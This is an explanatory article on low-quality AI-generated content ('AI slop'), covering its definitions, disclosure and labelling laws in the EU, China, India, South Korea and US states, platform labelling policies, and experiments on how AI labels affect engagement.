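# AI slop and disclosure: should low-quality AI-generated content be labelled, and why does so much of it go unlabelled?

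## What is AI slop, and what does it mean to disclose it?

AI slop is AI-generated content that people produce in volume, with little effort or checking, usually to win attention or money. It can be text, images, audio or video. A series of AI-generated images nicknamed "Shrimp Jesus", which spread on Facebook in March 2024, helped to popularise the term. In one of them, Jesus floats under water with shrimp in place of his arms and torso. Much AI slop reaches its audience without any notice that AI made it, and lawmakers, platforms and researchers disagree over whether its makers should have to disclose this.

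The Page that posted Shrimp Jesus had earlier shared clickbait links to a content farm, a website that exists mainly to show advertisements. Renée DiResta and Josh Goldstein mention this in the Stanford Internet Observatory's *How Spammers, Scammers and Creators Leverage AI-Generated Images on Facebook*, where they call the picture "(perhaps) obviously an artistic fantasy". Their full study, *How spammers and scammers leverage AI-generated images on Facebook for audience growth* (DiResta and Goldstein, 2024), examined 125 Facebook Pages that had each posted at least 50 AI-generated images. Most of the images had no indication of their origin. A crab version of Jesus, captioned "Made it with my own hands!", drew 209,000 reactions. The duller pictures seem to have fooled more people. An unlabelled AI kitchen with slightly wrong stove knobs got 40 million views, and commenters congratulated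 an AI-generated child on an AI-generated painting.

The word "slop" is much older than generative AI. Li and Banks (2026), in *Defective, Amplified, Contested*, trace it to around 1400 and found it on the message board 4chan from February 2010 as an insult for things like lazy, interchangeable films. People began applying it to AI pictures after the first popular image generators came out in 2022. Garson O'Toole (2024), writing to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, found "AI-generated slop" in a Rolling Stone article from January 2024. That May, an anonymous account on X predicted that "slop" would enter the dictionary as "spam" had, and two days later the software developer Simon Willison took up the word on his blog. The linguist Adam Aleksic, in The Star's *First came 'spam'. Now, with AI, we've got 'slop'* (2024), thought the word promising but said it had not yet reached a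 broad audience.

Cambridge Dictionary added the AI sense of "slop" in June 2025. Australia's Macquarie Dictionary made "AI slop" its word of the year that November, and Merriam-Webster chose plain "slop" in December. The American Dialect Society followed in January 2026. Ben Zimmer (2026), who chairs its new-words committee, noted that by then "slop" could be used on its own, with "AI" often understood.

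### Three definitions

Dictionaries define slop slightly differently. Merriam-Webster's definition, as reported in Fortune (2025), covers low quality, large quantity and the use of AI. Macquarie's, as reported in The New Daily's *Macquarie's word of the year is a load of slop* (2025), adds the condition that the content is "not requested by the user".

*Slop is the new name for unwanted AI-generated content* (Willison, 2024) defines slop as content that is "mindlessly generated and thrust upon someone who didn't ask for it". Willison later shortened this to "both unrequested and unreviewed". Both words concern what the sender did, so the definition excludes a chatbot's bad answer to your own question and an AI draft that somebody has checked and put their name to. His example of slop was a Microsoft travel guide that listed the Ottawa Food Bank as a tourist attraction.

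The definition works less well on a social media feed. Nobody requests any particular post there, so whether an AI-generated post is slop depends only on whether someone reviewed it, and a spammer who looks through a hundred images and posts the three most clickable has, in a sense, reviewed them. Willison has also used the term more broadly than he defined it. In April 2025 it came out that University of Zurich researchers had spent four months posting AI-written comments, some with invented life stories, on r/changemyview, a debating forum on Reddit. People had checked the comments before they went up, but Willison still called the project "grade A slop", "unrequested and undisclosed". In this case, the failure to disclose AI use took the place of the carelessness in his definition.

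Jessica Silbey and Woodrow Hartzog, law professors at Boston University, wanted a definition of slop that policymakers could use. In the abstract of their September 2026 draft, which appears in The Living Library's *AI Slop*, they define it as output of a probabilistic automated system that takes little exertion to produce, "asymmetrically burdens recipients" and "tends to degrade cultural domains". All three criteria are matters of degree. The first concerns how much thought and revision went into the output. The second concerns who has to do the work the sender skipped, typically a reader who must reread the output and fix errors the sender could have caught. The third concerns whether such output, in bulk and over time, degrades the field it enters.

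This test does not depend on quality. According to a summary of the draft by HaystackID, a legal-technology company, a polished report that nobody stands behind counts as slop, but a clumsy first draft does not. AI-generated earthquake alerts do not count either, because the field is better off with them, even though they take almost no effort and recipients bear the consequences of mistakes. A clear case of slop comes from the curl project, which maintains a widely used open-source tool for transferring data and used to pay for reports of security flaws. The share of reports that proved genuine fell from above 15 percent to below 5 percent in 2025, and the project stopped paying in January 2026. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, blamed a surge of AI-written reports, though his figures do not separate those from other poor reports.

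Shrimp Jesus fits the test less well. It surely took little effort to make, but a viewer who laughs and scrolls on bears hardly any burden, and some people like this material. Li and Banks describe an AI melodrama about a jilted ginger cat that has 186.5 million views. If such videos are slop under Silbey and Hartzog's test, it is mostly because of their effect on the feed as a whole, which is the hardest of the three parts to measure.

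In *A tentative taxonomy of AI slop*, Alexios Mantzarlis (2025), who writes for Indicator, a publication about online deception, classifies slop by purpose (political or economic) and by form (expressive or deceptive). According to his descriptions, quoted in *AI Slop and the Information Ecosystem* (Weedon, François and Ponak, 2026), expressive slop puts its creator's ideas in a "captivating but overtly artificial form". It usually has a prominent label, and its viewers mostly know what they are looking at. Deceptive slop is not deliberately marked as artificial and may pass for real when someone scrolls by quickly. Mantzarlis thinks most slop does not present itself as genuine.

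Of these writers, only Mantzarlis includes disclosure in the description of slop, and I doubt it belongs there. If prominent labelling is part of what makes slop expressive, we would learn nothing from finding that expressive slop usually carries labels. The scheme also has no obvious place for an absurd picture without a label, like Shrimp Jesus. Weedon and colleagues add that platforms would struggle to discern intent at scale.

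Weedon and colleagues' report came out of the "Slop Salon", a meeting of 20 people from technology companies, universities, journalism and advocacy groups that Columbia University hosted in March 2026. The participants did not agree on a definition, and their most persistent disagreements were about the concept itself. One breakout group drew a funnel that runs from useful AI content, through low-quality slop, to deliberate election misinformation and then fraud and child abuse material. Others objected that concentrating on the middle of the funnel would miss harms that nobody counts, such as the time people spend checking things. Weedon and colleagues also worry that "slop" could turn from a description into a partisan insult, as "fake news" did.

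Some scholars doubt that "slop" should be an insult. *Why Slop Matters* (Kommers, Duede and colleagues, 2026) argues that no formal line will ever separate slop from everything else, but that typical cases share three features: they seem competent on the surface but have little substance, they take far less effort than they would without AI, and they are suited to mass production. The paper also argues that slop meets a real demand for content too specialised for humans to make at a profit, and that critics once dismissed Norman Rockwell's paintings in much the same terms. *Why AI Slop Matters, but Not Like That* (Nishal, Sax and Kieslich, 2026) replies that this account neglects the social and technical setting in which slop circulates.

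For *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (2025), Chantal Shaib and colleagues at Northeastern University asked professional editors to mark up slop in news articles and answers to questions. The editors' judgments were subjective, though they did track how useful, accurate and well written a text was. Automated tools could not reliably reproduce their judgments. A rule requiring slop to be labelled would therefore need someone to make a subjective judgment in each case. Whether AI made something is a question of fact, and lawmakers have mostly based their disclosure rules on that.

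### AI-made, low-quality and deceptive

Whether AI was used is a poor guide to the other things people dislike in slop. An essay drafted with a chatbot need not be poor or misleading if the writer checks each claim and rewrites the weak passages. Clickbait can be both without any AI. In 2016, Macedonian teenagers used sensational fake news on Facebook to draw readers to websites full of advertisements. Librarians called cheap filler books "vendor slurry" before language models wrote them. In *AI slop* (2026), on Seth's Blog, the marketing writer Seth Godin describes a 400-page science fiction novel whose author proudly says that no AI was used. Godin gave up after two pages, and he considered the book slop even though its author had been honest.

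"Italian Brainrot", a TikTok craze of early 2025, features openly artificial cartoon characters such as Ballerina Cappuccina, a dancer with a coffee cup for a head, and a voice-over in a stereotyped Italian accent. People may find it worthless, but nobody takes the ballerina for a real person. By contrast, a fake news clip of a bombing that never happened will fool more people the better its quality is. EU law uses the term "deepfake" for AI-made images, audio or video that resemble real things and falsely appear authentic.

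Whether something deceives also depends on who sees it. The caption on crab Jesus was false, but hardly anyone could have believed it, while the kitchen with 40 million views may have misled people without a false word. An AI label doesn't show whether something is deceptive, because the careful essay and the fake bombing get the same notice. The label also has no bearing on Godin's novel.

### Four ways to disclose

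Disclosure here means any way of telling an audience or a platform that AI made or substantially altered a piece of content. These methods differ in who sees the disclosure and who has to act first.

| Form | Who sees it | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| Creator's statement, such as a caption, hashtag or byline note | People who see the post with its caption | The creator |
| Platform's label | Users of that platform | The platform, often after the creator ticks a box or software finds a mark |
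| Machine-readable mark, such as metadata or an invisible watermark | Software | The company behind the AI tool, and then someone who runs the software |
| Confidential declaration | Staff at a shop, journal or publisher | The creator, and then the staff if the public is to learn of it |

YouTube's system combines the first two. It relies on creators to declare "altered and synthetic content" voluntarily, and Weedon and colleagues report that the advocacy group Fairplay found the labels do not extend to YouTube Kids. A platform can also act without the creator. In August 2026 Spotify announced an "AI Persona" badge for artist identities that may not represent a real person. The badge concerns the artist's identity, so a human singer with a wholly AI-made backing track might never get one.

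An AI tool can add a machine-readable mark as it makes a file, so this step doesn't depend on the creator. California's version must convey, where feasible, the provider's name, the system and its version, the time of creation and a unique identifier. Content Credentials, the industry's standard for signed metadata, similarly record a file's origin and later edits. TikTok has partnered with the coalition behind that standard and is extending its automatic labels. But viewers see no label if the file loses its metadata along the way or the platform doesn't check for it. Viewers don't need software to see a visible watermark, but people could easily cover the one that OpenAI's now-defunct Sora app put on its videos.

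Confidential declarations get the least attention, perhaps because the public rarely sees them. The Virginia Law Review has its authors state on a form whether they used AI to support factual assertions, advance legal claims or generate text. Before it stopped paying rewards, curl made everyone who reported a flaw answer "Did you use an AI to find the problem or generate this submission?" Such answers help the people who must sort the submissions, but they don't help a library user who borrows an AI-written cookbook unless the shop or library passes the information on. Sarah Lamdan of the American Library Association thinks readers should know when they are choosing AI books.

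### Norm, rule and law

Disclosure can rest on three kinds of authority. One is a norm, a shared expectation that people uphold by approval and disapproval. Willison was trying to create a norm in 2024 when he called it rude to share unreviewed AI output. He argued that before the word "spam" caught on, not everyone saw that unwanted marketing messages were bad behaviour, and he hoped the word "slop" would make people see sharing such output the same way. A disclosure norm would go further than his norm of checking one's work, because people would be expected to mention the AI even when they had checked.

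A platform rule is a condition of using a service, and the owner or moderators enforce it by removing posts, cutting their reach, withholding payment or banning the account. Stenberg's policy at curl was to instantly ban anyone whose report his team judged to be slop. These rules apply only within the service. The Zurich researchers admitted breaking r/changemyview's rule against AI-generated comments, but when the moderators complained to the university, it at first defended the project as valuable and low-risk.

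A law binds people whether or not they have agreed to it, and a public authority can fine those who break it. The maximum fine for breaching the transparency duties in the EU's AI Act is 15 million euros or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for large companies and whichever is lower for smaller ones. But a law binds only the parties it names, and it is hard to enforce abroad. One cluster of six Pages in DiResta and Goldstein's sample, with more than 400,000 followers between them, had operators in Armenia, Georgia and the United States, all equally subject to Facebook's rules.

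Norms are least effective against operators like these. Fifty of the 125 Pages had changed their names, often switching to an entirely different subject. "Life Nature" had belonged to a touring band until somebody took it over in December 2023, and it gained about 300,000 followers in the week after its name changed. Those followers had no way of knowing who was posting the pictures, let alone of embarrassing that person for not labelling them.

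## What do laws and platforms require people to label?

Labelling laws can reach people who can't be shamed into labelling, and they differ mainly in what triggers them. Some apply to anything AI has made, and others only to content that could pass for real. A House of Commons Library briefing published in January 2026 names the two kinds of label, and Pellicano, a trainee solicitor at the law firm Reed Smith, explains them in a note for clients. A process-based label tells people that AI made or helped to make something, while an impact-based label warns them that it may deceive. One article of the European Union's AI Act requires something like both.

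### Article 50 of the AI Act

Article 50 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, sets transparency rules that have applied since 2 August 2026. Some of them cover chatbots, which must let people know they are talking to a machine, and systems that read emotions from faces or voices. Paragraphs 2 and 4 cover slop.

Paragraph 2 applies to providers, the companies that offer AI systems. Under the official wording on the European Commission's *Article 50* page, they must ensure that the audio, images, video and text their systems produce carry a machine-readable mark and that software can detect the output as AI-made, whatever its subject or quality. Tools that help with standard editing or leave the substance of the input unchanged are exempt. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), adopted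 on 20 July, apply this exemption to spell-checking, noise reduction, red-eye removal and text translation, but not to summarising or to inserting a person into a photograph. The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but national authorities will use them.

The Act requires that people get the information "at the latest at the time of the first interaction or exposure". For machine-readable marks, the Commission interprets first exposure as the moment when someone who wants to check a file opens a detection tool, so the marks need not be visible to a person scrolling past a picture on a phone.

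Paragraph 4 requires deployers, who use AI systems other than for personal, non-professional purposes, to disclose that AI generated or altered certain content. It covers deepfakes, which can be images, audio or video, and text that deployers publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. People must be able to perceive the disclosure without special software, so the provider's hidden mark isn't enough, and neither is a line in the terms of use.

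Suppose an advertising agency in Ohio uses an image generator to show a film star drinking a new cola, and the advertisement runs in Spain. Article 50 of the AI Act requires the generator's provider to put a mark in the file and the agency to add a notice that viewers can see. The drinks company has no duty under Article 50 if it only commissioned the campaign and had no say in whether or how the agency used AI. The social network that carries the advertisement has no duty either, because it only passes on what somebody else made. The Commission "strongly" encourages such companies to keep marks and labels intact, but the Act does not require them to.

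The EU's labelling rule for deepfakes can apply to people who post from outside the EU. The Commission considers that a deployer outside the EU foresees a deepfake's use in the EU if it posts it on the globally accessible internet. The law firm Faegre Drinker's *EU AI Act — Commission Confirms Transparency Code of Practice as Adequate* (2026) calls this a broad view. In theory, then, the operators outside the EU in DiResta and Goldstein's sample would have to label any new deepfake for European viewers.

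### What counts as a deepfake

The EU AI Act defines a deepfake as content that resembles "existing persons, objects, places, entities or events" and would falsely appear authentic or truthful. The Commission takes "existing" to cover subjects that could plausibly exist or have existed, not only real ones, because invented people and events can also mislead. Content showing an invented grandmother in an invented kitchen can therefore count as a deepfake.

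The Commission's resemblance requirement is also fairly loose. The content must be highly similar to its subject but need not be identical, and photographic realism makes it more likely, but not certain, to count as a deepfake. Whether the content "falsely appears" authentic depends on the content itself, the setting and the audience the maker could foresee, not on what the maker intended. If that audience is likely to include children or older people, who may be easier to fool, it can be enough that the content would fool them.

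Some of the Commission's examples resemble the content that fills social media feeds. The definition excludes elephants driving cars, a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower, and mice arguing about cheese in an advertisement. It includes cloned voices of a podcast's regular presenters, a synthetic chief executive congratulating the staff, and a product picture that makes the goods look better than they are.

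This test gives sensible results for the pictures in DiResta and Goldstein's study. The AI kitchen would need a label if a money-making Page generated and posted it today, because a kitchen like that could exist and people evidently believed it was real. Crab Jesus would not need one, and the AI melodrama about the ginger cat probably would not either, since real cats do not have human-style love affairs. The rule is a reasonable guide to which pictures might fool someone, but it was not meant to identify those that waste people's time.

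### Exemptions

The widest exemption is for personal use. The Act's obligations don't apply to people who use AI "in the course of a purely personal, non-professional activity", and the Commission's examples include someone who makes deepfakes in a personal capacity and shares them on social media. Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) point out in *Drowning in AI Slop*, an audit of four large platforms, that the exemption could excuse a large share of the people who post AI content.

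This exemption should excuse few slop businesses, though. The Commission treats trade, freelance work and any activity that brings a person regular economic benefit as professional. A teenager who earns advertising money from a video channel every month is therefore a deployer. Someone who has just opened a dozen channels and earned nothing yet is harder to classify. The Commission's wording also covers people who are "otherwise involved" in a business. That may include someone building up accounts to sell or monetise later, but an authority would first have to show that this was the plan.

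If a deepfake is part of an "evidently artistic, creative, satirical, fictional or analogous work", the deployer must still disclose it, but may do so in a way that doesn't spoil the work. This lighter duty covers a film with a de-aged actor, for example, and AI-generated music that resembles an existing artist's style. The Commission reads "evidently" strictly, so the ordinary rule applies if the nature of the work might be unclear to its audience. The ordinary rule also applies to deepfakes that are both creative and informative, and to a video of a synthetic influencer testing a sponsored product.

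A deployer need not label an AI-written article on a matter of public interest if a person has reviewed it or exercised editorial control over it, and someone holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. The Commission wants the reviewer to know the subject and, at a minimum, to check the facts. A grammar check or a review by another AI system is not enough. This exemption lapses if anyone uses AI to make substantive changes after the editor has signed off. The identity and contact details of whoever is responsible should also be easy to find.

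This is the closest any of these laws comes to Willison's idea of slop as unreviewed output. A website that posts AI-written articles on EU policy without review has to label them, and so does the author of an unreviewed, self-published AI book on climate change. But the duty applies only to text on matters of public interest. The Commission's list of these topics is long, running from politics, health and the environment to cultural developments that people might debate, but AI-generated fantasy novels and most product descriptions fall outside it. Willison's example of slop, the Microsoft travel guide, probably would too.

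Article 50 also exempts police and prosecutors where a law authorises their use of AI, but this exemption has little to do with slop.

### Dates, fines and the Code of Practice

Deployers have had to comply since 2 August 2026. Providers whose systems were already on the market by then got four more months to add machine-readable marks under an amending law, the AI Omnibus, which came into force on 27 July (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). That grace period ended on 2 December 2026 (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*), so the duty to mark has applied to older systems for only a few days.

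Deployers do not have to label images, recordings or videos they generated before 2 August 2026, even if they post them later, so older content may circulate without labels for years. For text, the Commission goes by the date of publication, so an article written by AI in July and posted unreviewed in September needs a notice if its subject is of public interest. The exemption for older images will make enforcement against image Pages awkward, because a file seldom carries reliable proof of when it was generated, and many operators have large stocks of images.

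Providers and deployers face the same maximum fine. Authorities set the amount case by case, considering factors such as how long the breach lasted, how serious it was and whether it was deliberate or careless. EU institutions that break the rules face fines of up to 750,000 euros. National market surveillance authorities handle most enforcement. According to the European Commission's question-and-answer page *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, the Commission's AI Office has only a limited role, chiefly over systems whose provider also makes the underlying model and over AI integrated into the largest platforms. Anyone may file a complaint.

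A label does not make unlawful content lawful. The Commission gives the example of a deepfake that someone flags as possible child abuse material, where the label does not affect whether the deepfake is illegal. Since 2 December 2026 the Act has also banned AI systems that make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. According to Jarovsky, the maximum fine for breaking that ban is 35 million euros or 7 percent of turnover, more than double the maximum for failing to label.

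The Act does not specify how to mark or label content, so the Commission sponsored a voluntary Code of Practice. Six independent experts drafted it with input from more than 180 stakeholders, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026). Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act* (2026) describes separate sections for providers and deployers, each with four commitments, and an annex of EU icons. Faegre Drinker reports that providers who sign must generally use both digitally signed metadata and an invisible watermark, because the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, concluded that no single technique is yet good enough. These providers must also offer detection tools, usually free of charge. Deployers who sign must show a clear visual label at first exposure, or give a spoken or written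 notice if the content is only audio.

Plain text cannot carry metadata, and the Code's requirements for plain text are simpler. According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*, Anthropic set out in August 2026 how it would mark text written by its model Claude.

The Code has 190 signatories. CADE's *EU transparency code for AI-generated content signed by 190 signatories* lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI among those that signed the section for providers. Reinisch (2026), in *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*, presents Meta's signature as a continuation of the labelling it announced in February 2024. Signing makes it easier for a company to show compliance, and authorities can count it in the company's favour when they set a fine, but they can still investigate signatories. Companies that don't sign have to prove by other means that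 their methods are adequate. The Code helps companies that already meant to comply, but it is unlikely to affect anonymous Page operators.

### Large platforms and the Digital Services Act

The AI Act does not regulate platforms that only host other people's content, but another EU law, the Digital Services Act of 2022, does. It requires very large online platforms, those with more than 45 million average monthly users in the EU, to assess and reduce the systemic risks that their services create, including harm to elections, public security and public health. Article 35(1)(k) lists one measure they could take, which is to make sure that realistic fakes are "distinguishable through prominent markings" and to give users an easy way to flag such content themselves.

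As Rijsbosch and colleagues explain, Article 35(1)(k) of the Digital Services Act makes labelling one option on a list, though it is often taken for a duty. A platform could choose other measures if they were reasonable, proportionate and effective. The pressure to label comes from less binding documents. The Commission's 2024 guidelines on elections recommend that deepfakes carry clear labels and that the labels stay on when users reshare the content. A 2025 code of conduct on disinformation commits its signatories, including Instagram, TikTok and YouTube, to policies against manipulative uses of generative AI. The Digital Services Act also requires platforms to apply their own terms, so a platform that has a labelling rule has a legal reason to enforce it. Fines for breaching the Act can reach 6 percent of a platform's worldwide turnover.

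Point (k) is broader than the AI Act in that it covers convincing fakes made by any technique, including Photoshop or ordinary computer graphics. Like the AI Act, it applies regardless of quality, and a feed full of talking fruit videos would not trigger it. Rijsbosch and colleagues also mention legal scholars who think that a missing AI Act label is unlikely to oblige a platform to remove a post.

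### Outside the EU

China has the broadest rules, the Measures for Labeling AI-Generated Synthetic Content, which took effect on 1 September 2025. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (Gao, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) describes China as the only country whose nationwide rules strictly require labels on all kinds of AI content in any public online space.

China's Measures place labelling duties on AI services, users and platforms. AI services must write a hidden label into the file's metadata and, where the output might confuse the public, add a notice that people can see or hear. Users who post AI-generated content must declare it and use the platform's labelling function. The platform must then check the file. If it finds the hidden label, it tells viewers that the content is AI-generated. If it finds no label but the user has declared the content, it tells viewers that AI may have generated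 it. If it finds neither but detects traces of AI, it marks the content as suspected AI-generated. A user can ask an AI service for a copy without the visible or audible notice, but the service must first tell the user that they are now responsible for labelling it, and must keep a record for at least six months. Nobody may maliciously remove, forge or hide a label. The Measures set no fines of their own and leave punishment to existing laws.

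Unlike the EU's rules, China's require users to declare AI content whether or not it looks real, and they don't exempt hobbyists.

India's amended rules for online intermediaries, in force since 20 February 2026, apply to "synthetically generated information", meaning audio or visual material that appears authentic and shows people or events in a way viewers are likely to take for real. They do not cover text on its own. Platforms with more than five million registered users in India must ask uploaders whether their material is synthetic, use technical means to check the answer, and label synthetic material prominently. A platform that knowingly allows unlabelled synthetic material risks losing its legal protection from liability for what its users post.

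South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, requires businesses that offer AI products and services to tell users when output comes from generative AI, and to do so clearly when the output is hard to tell from reality. The requirement is lighter for artistic work, as in the EU. The maximum fine is 30 million won, about 20,000 US dollars, but the government said at the outset that it would not impose fines for at least a year. The Act doesn't target people who only use an AI service to make videos, so it doesn't require Korean slop channels to label theirs.

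California took a similar approach in its AI Transparency Act, SB 942, passed in 2024 and amended in 2025 by AB 853. The amendment moved the starting date to 2 August 2026, the same day as Article 50. The law applies to providers whose generative AI systems have more than a million monthly users. They must put a hidden disclosure in the images, video and audio their systems produce, give users the option of a visible one, and offer a free detection tool. The law does not cover text or require creators to label their posts. The penalty is 5,000 dollars per violation, and each day counts separately. From 1 January 2027, AB 853 will also require large platforms to look for such provenance data and show users what they find, which could let viewers see the disclosure even if the person who posted the content doesn't label it.

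New York's law covers only advertising, so it does not apply to slop videos that aren't advertisements. Since June 2026, advertisers must conspicuously disclose any "synthetic performer" that they know is in an advertisement. The term means an AI-made figure that gives the impression of a human performer but is not a recognisable real one. The penalty is $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for each later one.

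The United Kingdom has no law that specifically requires AI labels. Pellicano thought it unclear in early 2026 whether one would follow, and Faegre Drinker found the position unchanged at the end of July. British publishers are instead subject to platform rules, advertising standards and consumer protection law. The House of Commons Library briefing found no consensus on how best to mark content or design a label, and noted that people may not understand whether "AI-generated" means wholly synthetic or partly edited.

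### What the platforms ask

Most people who post encounter labelling requirements through the platform's own rules. Rijsbosch and colleagues reviewed the policies of four platforms in early August 2026. Instagram requires a label on "photorealistic video or realistic-sounding audio" that has been digitally generated or altered, but not on still images. Meta announced the same requirement for Facebook in February 2024, so the company does not require a Page to label AI pictures of wooden carvings or birthday cakes, the main kind of image in the Stanford study.

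TikTok requires creators to disclose AI-generated or significantly edited content, including images, that shows "realistic-looking scenes or people". They can use TikTok's label or a clear caption, watermark or sticker. YouTube requires disclosure when creators use AI "to meaningfully alter or generate photorealistic content". X offers a label but doesn't require its use, although it prohibits certain kinds of synthetic and manipulated media.

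All four platforms also add labels themselves. Instagram, TikTok and YouTube look for signals from their own AI tools and for standard metadata. YouTube also uses an internal detection system that it doesn't describe in detail, and X does not disclose its method. These automatic labels can cover content that creators don't have to label. Instagram, for example, does not require anyone to label an AI still image, but it may label one itself if the file carries a recognised signal. Some labels on Instagram and YouTube appear only in the post's description, one or two taps away, while TikTok and X put all of theirs in plain view.

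Gao and colleagues surveyed a wider range of services, collecting policy and help pages from 40 popular social media platforms between April and June 2025 and coding each passage about AI-generated content. Of these platforms, 27 explicitly governed such content in some way, and 18 had provisions on disclosure or labelling. Those 18 include platforms that merely encourage disclosure or apply labels automatically. The data are a year and a half old, and platforms change these policies often. In January 2026, according to a British parliamentary briefing, X had no AI label apart from its users' Community Notes. It had one by August.

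Only nine of the 40 platforms defined AI-generated content or a related term, and their definitions conflicted. TikTok's definition included anything that deep learning or machine learning had generated or modified. Pixiv, a Japanese site for illustrators, counted only works produced entirely or mostly by AI. An illustrator who paints a scene by hand and has AI fill in the clouds has made AI-generated content by TikTok's definition but not by Pixiv's.

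### Five items under three sets of rules

The table assumes that the person posting regularly earns money from the account and made the item after 2 August 2026. The EU column covers the visible label that Article 50(4) requires of deployers. Providers must add the machine-readable mark whether or not the visible label is required, unless an exception such as standard editing applies. The YouTube column treats the picture as a short video. Where the rules are unclear, the entries are interpretations of their wording, not decisions by any authority.

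| Item | EU: must the maker add a visible label? | China: must the user declare it? | YouTube: must the creator disclose it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shrimp Jesus | No. Such a creature could not exist, and hardly anyone would be misled | Yes | Unclear. It is rendered somewhat like a photograph, but the scene is impossible |
| A channel of AI cartoon monkeys | No. Cartoon animals that behave like people do not pass for real | Yes | No. Cartoons are not photorealistic |
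| A realistic news video of a coup that never happened | Yes. It is a deepfake, and the lighter duty for fiction is unavailable if it looks like news | Yes | Yes |
| An AI-written web article that nobody reviewed | Only if it informs the public on a matter of public interest | Yes | The rule does not apply to text on websites |
| A real clip with AI dubbing | Probably, if the dub clones the speaker's voice and viewers could take it for real speech | Yes, for the synthetic voice | Unclear. The pictures are untouched, and the rule concerns photorealistic content |

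The Chinese column hardly varies because China's rule is based on whether content was made with AI. It is the only one of the three rules that reliably covers slop. It also covers a great deal that nobody would call slop, such as a careful dub of a deaf teacher's lecture for viewers in another country, so viewers cannot tell from the label whether they are looking at slop.

The EU and YouTube rules both exist largely for content like the coup video, but whether the EU requires a label depends on who made it. If a student made the video once as a joke and posted it from a personal account, the AI Act would not require a label, even if millions of people then panicked. YouTube's rule would still apply to the student.

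The dubbed clip is the hardest case because dubbing with a cloned voice is both translation and voice cloning. The Commission treats AI translation of text as standard editing, but it counts realistic speech in a specific person's voice as a change that providers must mark, and it lists cloned podcast voices as deepfakes. Much would depend on whether viewers expect a dub, as they may in a foreign film but not in a politician's speech. When the Code was still a draft, Pellicano listed routine dubbing among the lower-risk uses whose treatment would depend on how the final text defined a deepfake. YouTube has a separate notice for synthetic audio, so viewers there might learn about the dub even if the photorealism rule doesn't cover it.

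None of the fifteen answers depends on how good the item is. A monkey cartoon with a witty script gets the same treatment as one that a program assembled from random prompts. Where the test is realism, a more skilful fake can be more likely to need a label. A clumsy fake of a coup, with melting tanks and three-armed soldiers, might be too obvious to count as a deepfake in front of an alert audience, while a polished version would certainly count. In the EU, an editor who checks an AI article's facts and takes responsibility for it can publish it without a label, but no amount of checking removes the duty to label a realistic AI photograph.

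Some platforms have rules about the quality of AI content, but these rules don't require labels. Gao and colleagues found five platforms that restrict AI content because of its ownership, value or quality, and six that limit the money people can make from it. A platform that considers monkey cartoons worthless can refuse to pay for them without deciding whether viewers might mistake them for real footage.

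## What does an AI label do to the people who see it?

Labelling rules mostly ignore quality, so viewers have to decide for themselves what to make of an AI label. Researchers have mostly studied their reactions with survey experiments. They randomly assign people to see the same post with or without a label, so any average difference in the answers should come from the label. Many studies report this difference in standard deviations (SD), which measure how widely answers vary from person to person. The effects of AI labels are often around 0.2 SD, and a fall of that size would move someone from the middle of a group to about the 42nd percentile.

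### Likes, shares and views

The broadest evidence on engagement comes from TikTok. In *Made with AI*, Carney, Riveros and Tully (2026) analysed user behaviour after the platform introduced its disclosure policy. They also ran eight preregistered experiments, with plans fixed before data collection. Disclosure reduced engagement in both the TikTok data and the experiments. According to *"Made with AI" gets lower engagement*, a summary by the newsletter Science Says, the TikTok data covered 1,135,817 posts from 8,650 accounts. Posts known to be AI-made got 7 to 8 percent fewer likes and 7 percent less engagement overall.

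The TikTok data alone cannot prove that labels cause this loss, because creators decide which posts to label, and those posts might have done worse anyway. The experiments avoid this problem because the researchers decided who saw a disclosure.

Carney and colleagues traced the penalty to weaker "parasocial connection", the one-sided bond that people feel with a creator they follow. The bond weakened partly because viewers thought the creator had made less effort. Science Says reports that viewers rated the effort 15.6 percent lower and felt 14.5 percent less connected. The researchers ruled out worries about quality, wariness of artificial content and a general dislike of AI as explanations. The penalty disappeared when the AI tool seemed to need skill, as with Photoshop's Neural Filters.

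A laboratory study found much larger losses. Seeger, Wessel and Lehrer (2026), in *AI Content Labeling and User Engagement on Social Media*, ran two online experiments with 325 and 371 participants, who looked at Instagram profiles with pictures labelled "human-created", "AI-enhanced" or "AI-generated". An article for Copenhagen Business School, Sørensen's *AI labels reduce social media engagement*, gives the approximate drop in emotional engagement compared with the human-created label:

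| Type of post | AI-enhanced | AI-generated |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional, such as a travel influencer's sunset | 24 points | 46 points |
| Informative, such as the features of a new product | 13 points | 27 points |

Participants who learned only afterwards that AI had enhanced an emotional post reacted about 13 points less negatively. Late disclosure did not help when the post was entirely AI-generated.

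Three differences between the studies may help explain why the drop was 46 points in the laboratory but only 7 percent on TikTok. Seeger and colleagues asked about feelings, and people may like a post without feeling much. Their comparison posts also carried a "human-created" label, which posts in a real feed rarely have, so part of the gap may reflect a preference for human work. And their participants had a reason to look at the labels. Michael Wessel, one of the three researchers, told Sørensen that by Meta's own figures only about 0.006 percent of users engaged with its AI labels. The TikTok figure is therefore probably the better guide to how much a small label hurts a creator today. The effect could grow if labels become harder to miss, and YouTube announced in May 2026 that its labels would become much more prominent.

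Some experiments found that labels had little or no effect on engagement. Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, showed 7,579 Americans real social media posts with images that journalists or fact-checkers had identified as both AI-generated and misleading. A plain "AI-generated" label had little effect on whether people said they would share or like the post. Gamage and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Synthetic Content*, tested ten label designs, and none changed engagement. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Impact of Label Detail and Content Stakes on User Perceptions*, found with 105 participants that adding detail to a label did not change engagement, but how much was at stake in the image did.

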